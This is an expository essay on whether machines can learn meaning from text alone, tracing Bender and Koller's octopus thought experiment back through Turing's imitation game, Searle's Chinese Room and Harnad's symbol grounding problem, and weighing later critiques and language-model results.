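# The octopus thought experiment and its forerunners: the Turing test, Searle's Chinese Room and Harnad's symbol grounding problem

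## The octopus thought experiment and the Turing test

The octopus test is a thought experiment about whether a machine can learn the meaning of language from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) describe an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate one of the islanders from the messages alone, but fails when the other needs practical help. The octopus represents a language model, which Bender and Koller define as a system trained only to predict strings of text. People now also use the term for systems that learn from human feedback or process images.

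The argument about machines, conversation and understanding was seventy years old by then. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through written conversation. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could connect to the things they stand for.

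### Form, meaning and the quarrel of 2018

Form is whatever one can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning links those forms to something outside language. As form, the word "coconut" is seven letters, or a run of pulses on a telegraph line. Someone who uses the word usually wants to get something across about a fruit, and the letters by themselves do not reveal which fruit. (Bender and Koller define meaning more exactly, through what speakers intend to communicate.)

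Bender and Koller claim that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The claim is a priori because they argue from what the training data contain. If they are right, a bigger model or longer training on the same kind of data would not help.

The dispute predates the paper by two years. Julian Michael (2020) recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* that a blog post and a reply to it set off a long Twitter exchange in 2018, which participants remember as the Semantics Megathread. The participants argued over whether a model that has seen only raw text can learn what a sentence means. Sebastian Ruder (2018) took a middle position in *Learning Meaning in NLP*, a newsletter for researchers in the field. He held that learning to predict text gives a model some signal about meaning, but that the model needs further built-in assumptions to reach a fuller notion of it.

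Google's BERT, from late 2018, learns by filling in words blanked out of sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from early 2019, learns by predicting the next word. Both did well on many standard tasks, and researchers began writing that such models "understand" or "comprehend" language. Bender and Koller thought this imprecise language was contributing to hype in the press, and they wrote their paper to restore the distinction between form and meaning. It won the Best Theme Paper award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the theme was taking stock of the field.

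### The story

Two fluent speakers of English, A and B, live alone on separate islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an undersea cable, which A and B use to type messages to each other. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, finds the cable and listens in. O cannot visit or see the islands. It knows no English at first, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns.

In time, O can predict with great accuracy how B will answer whatever A types. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and may infer that they can often replace one another. But O has never encountered any of the things A and B write about, so it could not pick out the coconut if shown a coconut, a mango and a rope.

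Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. How long the deception lasts depends on what A wants to talk about.

O can handle small talk fairly easily. A and B have spent many evenings exchanging trivial notes about their days, so O has plenty of examples, and the purpose of such messages is mostly company. A reply only has to sound like B and follow sensibly from the last message. O can produce one from patterns alone, because the reply doesn't have to match anything in particular on either island.

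One day A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went and what could be better. O cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it can look for earlier messages with similar wording, recall that B tended to respond to them with praise, and send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller comment that A has then supplied all the meaning herself, by reading an opinion about catapults into a phrase that O picked because B tended to answer similar messages that way.

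Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. Praise or another stock phrase won't help her now. Useful advice has to fit the sticks and the bear, so whoever gives it must be able to connect the words to the things they refer to, and then think of a new way to use those things. O can do neither, and Bender and Koller say it would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

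The three episodes differ in how much a good reply depends on the state of A's island. Bender and Koller also let O be as intelligent as anyone likes, so that its failure can only be due to what it had to learn from. If O were an ordinary octopus or a small computer model, a reader might blame its failure on a lack of intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He argues that answering it from the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" would amount to something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. He therefore replaces the question with another that he considers closely related and much less ambiguous.

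Turing's substitute starts as a parlour game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room puts written questions to both, ideally by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The interrogator has to work out which of the two is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before, so his test compares error rates over many games. Later in the paper he restates the question with a man as the machine's rival, which is closer to the version most people know. Copeland (2004) points out in *The Essential Turing* that Turing's earlier paper "Intelligent Machinery" ends with a more restricted form of the test.

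Turing used written communication to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and saw no point in penalising a machine for its looks. The interrogator may raise any subject. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is too low by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

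Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. It took longer than that, but van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that current models can pass the Turing test. Turing also recognised that failing the test would not prove that a machine cannot think, since it might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is so unlike human thought that it plays badly. He conceded that this was a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well.

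One of Turing's replies to critics resembles the octopus thought experiment. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine being examined on its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this. These questions concern a poem and what its words suggest to people, which would be easier for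 O than working out how to use sticks against a bear.

Turing also suggested ways such a machine might learn English. One was to give it the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it like a child, by pointing things out and naming them. He did not think eyes or legs were strictly necessary, because the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". O only overhears while it learns, and nobody points things out to it or answers it.

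### Why the octopus faces a weak form of the test

Bender and Koller call O's deception a weak form of the Turing test because A has no reason to suspect that she is talking to a nonhuman. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, can compare their answers, and chooses questions to expose the machine. A has only one correspondent, whom she takes for an old friend. She asks about catapults because she wants to learn about them, and would notice the deception only if an answer struck her as odd.

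In other ways O has a harder task than Turing's machine. It must pass for B, whose habits A knows well, whereas Turing's machine may imitate any human it likes. It also has to keep up the imitation indefinitely, rather than for Turing's five minutes. Turing let witnesses boast as much as they please of their strength or heroism, since the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The bear attack does require a practical demonstration, because although O still produces only text, A will act on that text and find out whether it was any good.

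Readers who took the story as a proposal for an actual test soon objected that B might never have heard of bears either, and that people also give vague and useless answers. Michael replies that the story is meant as an illustration and that nobody should use it for diagnosis. Bender and Koller start from the premise that O had no access to meaning and conclude that some "sufficiently sensitive test" will expose it. They do not infer from O's failure that O lacks meaning. In the online discussion at the conference, Koller said that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a learner.

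This protects the argument from quibbles about the bear example, but it also makes the argument hard to refute by experiment. If the claim is that the system would fail some test, a defender can respond to every success by saying that the test was not sensitive enough. Michael makes this point himself, and adds that failures on particular prompts deserve the same scepticism. The argument therefore depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that O never had access to meaning.

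### Did Bender and Koller misdescribe Turing?

Bender and Koller write that Turing argued a machine "can be said to 'think'" if a judge cannot distinguish it from a human after a written conversation with each. Michael objects that this gets Turing's purpose wrong. He thinks Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one about testable behaviour, so that nobody would need to define thinking.

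Turing's own words give Michael a good deal of support. On the first page of his paper, Turing said he would "replace the question by another", and he later called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He held to this in a BBC discussion, recorded on 10 January 1952 according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, where he said he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition.

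But Turing does not drop the original question entirely in the 1950 paper. He refers in passing to the game as "our criterion for 'thinking'". He admits that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", since people will disagree about whether the substitute is fair, and then spends many pages on objections to the idea that machines can think. His comparison of the game with an oral examination also suggests that he thought it had some bearing on understanding. Bender and Koller do distort the paper when they present his proposal to change the question as an answer to the old one, but the distortion is milder than Michael's account suggests.

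Bender and Koller's argument survives the correction because they leave open whether passing the Turing test would make a system intelligent, and predict only that a system trained on form alone would fail a good enough version. The correction does show that their question differs from Turing's. Someone who follows Turing all the way will ask what O can do, and may see no reason in principle why an unlimitedly clever learner could not learn to produce exactly the strings that B would produce. Bender and Koller also ask whether O has learned what the strings mean, which they treat as a separate question.

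### The forerunners in the paper

The disputed sentence about Turing comes from section 3.2 of Bender and Koller's paper, a short passage on meaning and intelligence that discusses the three older texts in turn. After Turing, they bring in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that people became attached to even though it worked by simple rules. They observe that people very readily credit machines with understanding, so anyone who designs a test for it has to be careful. They illustrate this danger with Searle's Chinese Room, a system that seems from the outside to understand Chinese although nothing inside it does. They then turn to learning, and write that since people use language to talk about the world, a learner has to connect words with the world, which is what Harnad called the symbol grounding problem.

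They set all this out before introducing the octopus, so they plainly did not present the thought experiment as unprecedented. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise teach the Chinese Room, symbol grounding and the octopus as successive steps of one sceptical case. Harnad also makes the connection in a blog post, *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding*. He writes that Bender's distinction between form and meaning is really about the symbol grounding problem, which she cites but, as far as he can see, has no proposal for solving.

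## Searle's Chinese Room: perfect answers without understanding

Bender and Koller expect that a machine that has not learned meaning will eventually give an answer that reveals this. Forty years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) described a system that would never give such an answer, and argued that it would still understand nothing.

### The man in the room

Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

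Searle did not object to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called weak AI. He argued against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

To test this view, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He is locked alone in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols by shape alone, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns answers, and the English rules the program.

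In time his Chinese answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. Both sets of answers seem equally good to a reader, but he understands only the English ones. He can therefore pass the Turing test in both languages while understanding only one, and Searle concludes that passing is not enough to establish understanding.

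The argument applies to any program, not just Schank's. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out the program by hand and still know no Chinese. A computer running it has nothing that the person lacks, so running a program is not sufficient for understanding. Searle is more cautious about the claim that such programs explain human understanding. He admits he has not shown it to be false, and says only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

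The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea of a person carrying out a program back to Turing. In 1948 he described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. The encyclopedia also separates Searle's narrow conclusion, that programming alone cannot produce understanding, from a broader one about minds. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, but that thinking depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology. He left open whether other materials could have the same powers. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on a view about biology, since their octopus has a living brain and they still say that it cannot learn meaning from the messages on the cable.

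### Two replies, and whether they would help the octopus

Searle had presented the example to several AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Some people might insist that a subsystem inside him now does. Searle answered that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

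This answer is not decisive, because running the program might produce an understanding of Chinese that the man himself lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they might produce someone who understands English and no Chinese. But Searle can fairly object that the only reason anyone has given for thinking that the system understands Chinese is that it passes the Turing test, and he disputes whether that is a good enough reason.

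The systems reply gives little support to the claim that the octopus understands English. O has no rule book. It found the patterns itself and keeps them in its head, so it is already in the position of Searle's man after he has memorised everything. Bender and Koller's objection would also apply to the claim that a part of O, rather than O itself, understands English, because everything that part knows of English came from the same messages.

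Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle observed that they were already conceding that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since they were adding causal relations with the outside world. He did not think these additions would produce understanding. If he takes the computer's place inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still following rules, and he never sees what is in front of the camera.

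For the octopus, the same change would matter a great deal. If O could climb ashore and watch A use the words "coconut" and "rope", it would have the kind of evidence it lacked, and Bender and Koller's argument would no longer apply. Searle's answer would not stand in the way, because O would see the coconut with its own eyes, and he readily credits animals such as apes and dogs with mental states about things around them. His answer does apply to a computer model that learns from images, since the images reach it as more numbers. Searle thinks that no kind of input can rescue a system that merely runs a program, whereas Bender and Koller think that the right input might. (Harnad, too, gave robots a larger role than Searle did.)

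### Where the rules come from

Searle can assume that his man gives flawless answers because programmers write the man's rules. They keep getting better at it, and they can put into the rules whatever they know about restaurants or bears. O has no programmers and must find its own rules in the messages that A and B happen to send, so its success depends on whether those messages contain enough information. Michael makes a similar distinction in *To Dissect an Octopus*. He writes that Searle denies thought to a rule-following machine however well it behaves, while Bender and Koller are concerned with what a learning system would need in its training.

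The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of ready-made rules in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test just by looking things up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

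Bender and Koller consider something similar when they ask whether O might see so much text that no message is new to it. They answer that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. Block's list is finite, since people can type only so much in an hour, though it is far too long for anyone to write out. Bender and Koller's objection would hold even for a finite list, because O would have to wait for A and B to send every message it might need, whereas Block's programmers understand English and decide in advance which conversations are sensible. This rules out success by memory alone, but leaves open whether O could generalise well enough to answer messages it has never seen.

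### Testing the prediction of failure

Bender and Koller ran a small experiment. They gave GPT-2 texts to continue, including A's plea for help against the bear and simple sums such as "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 mostly failed to give coherent advice, and it either got the sums wrong or did not answer them. Bender and Koller took this as a sign that GPT-2 did not know what its sentences meant. They added that such arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

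Michael thinks this was a poor test. O is tested on what it learned to do, which is imitate B. GPT-2 learned to continue text from the web, where a correct answer does not always follow a question, so a wrong continuation doesn't necessarily show that the model can't answer. He also cites Allyson Ettinger's experiments with BERT, whose top two guesses for completing "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". BERT had learned to predict what people write, which often differs from what is true, so these guesses don't necessarily show that it failed to understand "not". Michael illustrates the difference by asking whether one is more likely to read "pigs fly" or "pigs walk".

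The claim about arithmetic failed almost immediately. In 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-3. Michael reports that it got the sums right and produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so it was a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, and its correct sums refute their claim about any pure language model. The bear result is weaker evidence. Branwen had to adjust the prompt carefully, and Michael suspects that GPT-3 was roughly reproducing National Park Service advice from its training data, whereas A, in the story, needs someone to think of a new use for the sticks.

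Searle would not have taken correct sums as evidence that a computer understands arithmetic. He wrote that a computer will answer "2 plus 2 equals?" with "4" but have no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything at all.

Language models have since done well in Turing tests with human judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each judge hold two written conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and say after five minutes which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which was given no character to play, was chosen 21 per cent of the time, slightly less than ELIZA at 23 per cent. Judges facing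 GPT-4.5 in character were right 27 per cent of the time, whereas Turing had forecast a maximum of 70 per cent.

Five minutes of chat is a weaker test than the bear attack, but current models also do well on practical questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that models often gave plausible replies to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Today's models give detailed, usable advice on such problems, suggest new uses for objects a user has to hand, and solve mathematical problems far harder than three plus five. Most of them have had training beyond predicting text, so they fall outside Bender and Koller's (2020) definition and do not directly refute their prediction about systems that learn from form alone. But anyone who still expects such a system to fail needs to name a task it would fail, and the tasks Bender and Koller chose no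 longer look like good candidates.

In the online discussion at the 2020 conference, which Michael quotes, Bender said that the story was meant to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", and that it didn't really matter when O could fool A. She did not regard the bear attack as a test for systems to pass, but she and Koller had still named a specific limit and got it wrong. Their mistake does not show that GPT-3 had learned meaning, but it is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what a system trained only on text cannot do.

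### An octopus that nobody finds out

Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the octopus story without predicting that the octopus will fail. Their octopus cuts the cable and answers both castaways, who may never notice. They reason that if current models can often give plausible advice about catapults, a superintelligent octopus should do so even more reliably. They still expect readers to feel that its messages have no meaning beyond what the castaways read into them, but they go on to argue that this intuition is wrong about some language models.

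In this version, O's behaviour no longer distinguishes it from Searle's man, since both give perfect answers. The only difference is that the man received his rules from programmers, while O worked out its own. The story also loses its practical warning, because if A gets sound advice about the bear and survives, it makes no difference to her whether O knew what a bear was.

Explaining why O lacks meaning also becomes harder. To advise A well in a situation that nobody had described before, O must have learned a lot from the messages about how sentences about sticks, bears and frightened people fit together. Bender and Koller can still argue that the messages did not contain what O needed to learn meaning, but they can no longer use the bear attack to show what difference the lack of meaning makes.

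### The case for ignoring both stories

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT has a mind, and advise readers to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese Room. They point out that hundreds of millions of people, in billions of conversations, have judged that ChatGPT understands their questions, even though they know it is not alive. They argue that if the reactions of a few linguists and philosophers to "a weird little story about an octopus" count as evidence, these judgments about a real system should count for far more.

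Searle considered a similar point in 1980. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with mental states as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. The behaviour of the users Cappelen and Dever describe suggests that he was wrong about what people would do, but the users may still be mistaken. People became attached to ELIZA too, and the number of such judgments adds little evidence if they all come from the same tendency to see a mind behind fluent text. Cappelen and Dever defend these judgments over several chapters, and their case depends more on that defence than on how many users share them.

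Cappelen and Dever's objection to the theory behind the octopus is stronger. They acknowledge that Bender and Koller may be arguing from a view of meaning rather than from anyone's reaction to the story, but say that the view should then be a good one. Bender and Koller treat O's inability to pick out a coconut as a sign that it does not know what "coconut" refers to, which Cappelen and Dever call an "insane standard". They favour externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's connections to the world and to other speakers. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's example, someone whose beliefs about the logician Kurt Gödel are all wrong can still use his name to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they can talk about them. They think ChatGPT's training text connects it in a similar way to the things people have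 written about.

On this view, the cable might connect O to A's coconuts, although Cappelen and Dever say they have no view about the octopus. A defender of Bender and Koller could answer that a person who is wrong about Gödel can connect many other words to things they have seen, whereas O has no such English words. Kripke also thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. O may be unable to form that intention, since Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it would even realise the signals have meaning. Still, the coconut, mango and rope test does not by itself show that O's words fail to refer.

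Cappelen and Dever say that Searle was making basically the same point as Bender and Koller, but externalism threatens his argument less. When the man copies out the Chinese word for "hamburger", it may well refer to hamburgers, but he still doesn't know that it does, and Searle's argument is about what the man understands.

### Defending Turing

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, begins with three statements that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and these models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. Bender and other colleagues had introduced the term "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Searle's argument is a reason to reject the first statement. Rapaport questions whether there is a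 single Turing test. "Credulous" judges, mostly ordinary users, take fluent output as a sign of intelligence, while "incredulous" experts look for abilities they think the models still lack. He concludes that Turing was right, and that it matters less what intelligence really is than whether we take a model to be intelligent.

Rapaport also argues that describing how a system works does not settle what it can do. A language model works by predicting words and a person's brain by firing neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that the firing of neurons somehow produces meaning. In everyday life we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking at their neurons. Searle had heard a version of this argument and replied that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought it had to be more than running a program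 and producing the right output.

Rapaport is willing to leave that question open and accepts that language models may not be intelligent. He is more worried that people will believe what the models write, because it reads like the work of an intelligent author even when it is false. He therefore recommends thinking critically about any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A should judge the advice about the sticks the same way, even if she is sure it came from B.

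## Harnad's symbol grounding problem: learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's paper, and he agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1990 he asked what could give symbols meaning if a program cannot.

Harnad was writing about the theory that the mind is a symbol system. In such a system, rules manipulate tokens based only on their shapes, and people can interpret the tokens as meaning something. *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, an encyclopedia article (Harnad, 2003), uses numerals as an example. The numeral "2" looks nothing like a pair of things. A calculator combines it with other numerals by rule, and the result makes sense to whoever reads it, but the calculator understands numbers no more than a sheet of paper does. Harnad calls this kind of meaning "parasitic" on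 the meanings in people's heads. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, without anyone interpreting them.

Harnad's question is narrower than Searle's. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Searle asked whether a machine understands, while Harnad asked how its symbols could be about anything. Harnad was also more hopeful, because he thought the problem had a solution.

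### Two ways to learn from a dictionary

Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Harnad's sample entry, for "zebra", consists of the characters for "horse" and "striped". A learner who doesn't know those characters looks them up, finds more unknown characters and looks those up too. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round because the learner can keep going forever without finding out what any character stands for.

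Harnad considered this task difficult but not impossible, because people who break codes or decipher ancient scripts do something very similar. He thought they succeed because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. They count how often each sign occurs, and they can guess what an enemy government is likely to be writing about.

Harnad then supposes that the learner has no other language and must learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. He thinks this is impossible, and he compares this version to a computer whose symbols are connected only to other symbols.

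O, the octopus, doesn't quite fit either case. It is close to the first-language learner because it has no human language to translate into. But it knows the sea, and codebreakers rely on experience of the world as well as on language. If A and B often complained about storms, an octopus that felt the same storms might notice which word turned up in rough weather. Bender and Koller's argument excludes this, because O is supposed to learn from the messages alone, and the weather would be a second source of information. A language model has no such experience to compare its text with. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's words may have even less meaning than O's, since O is at least a living animal with motives.

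### From horses to zebras

Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way", for instance through a camera. Harnad thought this skipped the hard part, picking out the things the symbols refer to. He proposed a way to do this that starts from the senses.

When someone looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and Harnad supposed that the brain forms a copy of that shape, which he called an iconic representation. By superimposing two copies, the brain can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. These copies aren't enough to recognise a horse as a horse, because horses cast countless different shapes as they move, and some are very like those of mules and donkeys.

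To identify a horse, the brain needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things people might confuse with them. Harnad thought that people learn most of these features from experience, and that a neural network could learn them too. The network would receive the sensory copies together with feedback about the correct names, and would adjust its connections until it named horses correctly. The word "horse" would then be connected to horses by a route that did not run through other words.

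If the learner has grounded "stripes" in the same way, and the dictionary defines "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", the learner could recognise a zebra without ever having seen one. The new word gets its grounding from the two old ones. Harnad expected that the rest of the language could be built up this way from a basic set of grounded words and a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

He and his colleagues later worked out how large that stock would have to be, as he describes in *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024). They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They left out words such as "if", which have uses but don't refer to anything. Definitions are circular, so the arrows form loops, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every loop. A learner who knew those words from some other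 source could learn all the others from definitions. The set has about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work. Harnad warns that this is not a model of how children learn, since lexicographers write these dictionaries for adults. But the result suggests that O would not need to see everything on the islands. It would still need to connect a modest vocabulary to things, and it can't begin to do that from the messages alone.

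### A Turing test with a body

In Turing's game a machine only receives and returns words, so it can do well without any grounding. Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, which also requires the machine to perceive things and act on them as a human can. In his 2003 article he compares the ordinary test to being someone's pen-pal for life. To pass the Total Turing Test, a robot would have to live among people for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from them.

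The extended test can also detect an octopus whose letters are perfect. No amount of correspondence would distinguish O from B, but O would still be unable to pick out a coconut if someone put one in front of it.

Searle had said that he could take the computer's place inside a robot and still understand nothing. Harnad thinks this argument works against a chatbot but fails against a robot. A program does the same thing whatever runs it, so a man with a rule book can do everything a chatbot's computer does. But sensing light and gripping a coconut are physical processes, which nobody can carry out just by following a program. Searle could therefore do only the computer's share of the robot's work. Harnad's own design wouldn't contain a separate symbol-handling part for him to take over, because its symbols would all depend on their links to the senses.

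This answers Searle's argument without showing that the robot would understand anything. Searle could still ask why lenses and motors should produce understanding if the calculations connected to them do not. Harnad conceded in 2003 that even a robot that passed the test might have no conscious experience, and that grounding might therefore be necessary for meaning but not sufficient.

### How close Harnad came to the octopus

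In a note to his dictionary example, Harnad adds that learning Chinese as a first language would be just as impossible with all of Chinese literature, every computer program and anything else that people can put into symbols. Bender and Koller give essentially the same answer to anyone who hopes that more text will help, and by 2020 there were systems it could apply to.

Another of Harnad's notes resembles the bear attack. It describes programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while and then get one wrong, such as whether a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He took such blunders as a sign that the programs' knowledge was ungrounded. Programmers could keep adding facts, but in his view this only meant a few more turns on the merry-go-round. They would also read their own understanding into the output, as A does with O's praise for her catapult.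 Harnad called this effect the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors".

Current language models easily answer questions like the one about the telephone, so this symptom no longer appears, and the same is true of Bender and Koller's arithmetic example. But Harnad was more careful than Bender and Koller about what depended on the symptom. He wrote that grounding is a problem for people who want to explain the mind, and that if ungrounded systems can do everything AI researchers want, there is no reason to insist that the symbols mean anything to the systems.

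Harnad did not foresee a neural network that learned from text alone. In 1990 he held that neural networks escape the symbol grounding problem because they aren't symbol systems. Their connections don't combine according to a grammar, as the parts of a sentence do. In his scheme, networks would link names to sensory input. BERT and GPT-2 are neural networks, but they had only names to learn from and no sensory input to link them to. Bender and Koller applied the grounding problem to these systems, which made it depend on what a machine learns from rather than on whether it is a symbol system.

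Harnad's exemption for networks was shaky. He himself noted that a computer can simulate a network by manipulating symbols, and that if the simulation can do everything the network can, the network may be just a special kind of symbol system.

### All the books in Thailand

In 2023, Bender returned to something like Harnad's dictionary in a post called *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, which her lecture slides present as an update to the octopus. She asks readers who know no Thai to imagine having access to every book in the library except those with pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. Could they learn to understand the language? The blog Observational Epidemiology (2025) reprints the opening of the post and takes its lesson to be that even an intelligent algorithm could not understand its own output. Bender writes of the language model, "The only knowledge it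 has is knowledge of distribution of linguistic form" (quoted in Bjarnason 2023).

Readers can picture themselves in the library more easily than they can picture being an octopus, and they know that they wouldn't fail to learn Thai there for lack of intelligence. But the visitor would be learning a second language, which Harnad considered difficult but possible. A patient visitor could work out the Thai digits from the page numbers, then look for dates and prices, and perhaps recognise a cookery book by its lists of quantities. Bender can answer that all of this relies on knowing how books and kitchens work, which the visitor did not learn from the Thai text. That is fair, but it means that readers have to imagine lacking most of what they know before they can learn anything about a language model from the library example.

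Others doubt that a learner needs such outside knowledge. Earlier in 2023, in a mailing-list discussion of an interview with Bender, Giovanni Santostasi considered a computer that has only the patterns of words in books, with no dictionary or translation. He thought a powerful one could learn the language "to some extent" by tracking which words occur together, though its understanding might be incomplete. Bender and Koller allow that O can learn such patterns. His argument therefore challenges their view only if knowing the patterns is part of knowing what the words mean.

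### Vectors instead of symbols

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers that it adjusts as it learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière think these vectors merely replace Harnad's merry-go-round of symbols with a "carousel of numbers". Their vector grounding problem is whether a model's vectors can be about anything outside language.

Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links from a word to other words, to stored images or to a database, and the process by which two speakers make sure they understand each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves the problem, because each connects one representation to another. In their view, the solution requires referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees, but thinks the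 problem remains unsolved.

They say Harnad's own solution fails on these terms. If "horse" is linked to a stored image of a horse, something still has to make the image an image of horses. They illustrate this with imaginary implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The network would link words, sights and movements of every kind, but it would have learned only from recordings, never directly from the world.

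This is a good argument against the idea that adding pictures must solve the problem. It is weaker against Harnad, who had said that an iconic representation by itself means no more than the image in a camera. He wanted a machine that could find a horse and do something with it, and the network in the example has never done anything. He has since made the role of action clearer. In 1990 he left motor skills aside and assumed that his account of the senses would extend to them, but in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) he calls the motor side critical.

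Coelho Mollo and Millière's alternative has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of other people's words. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it, so they also require that the system has kept the state because carrying this information helped it succeed. They argue that chatbots meet this condition through the training they receive after learning to predict text, when people reward accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how things are, so this training favours internal states that carry information about the world and gives the model a standard by which it can be wrong.

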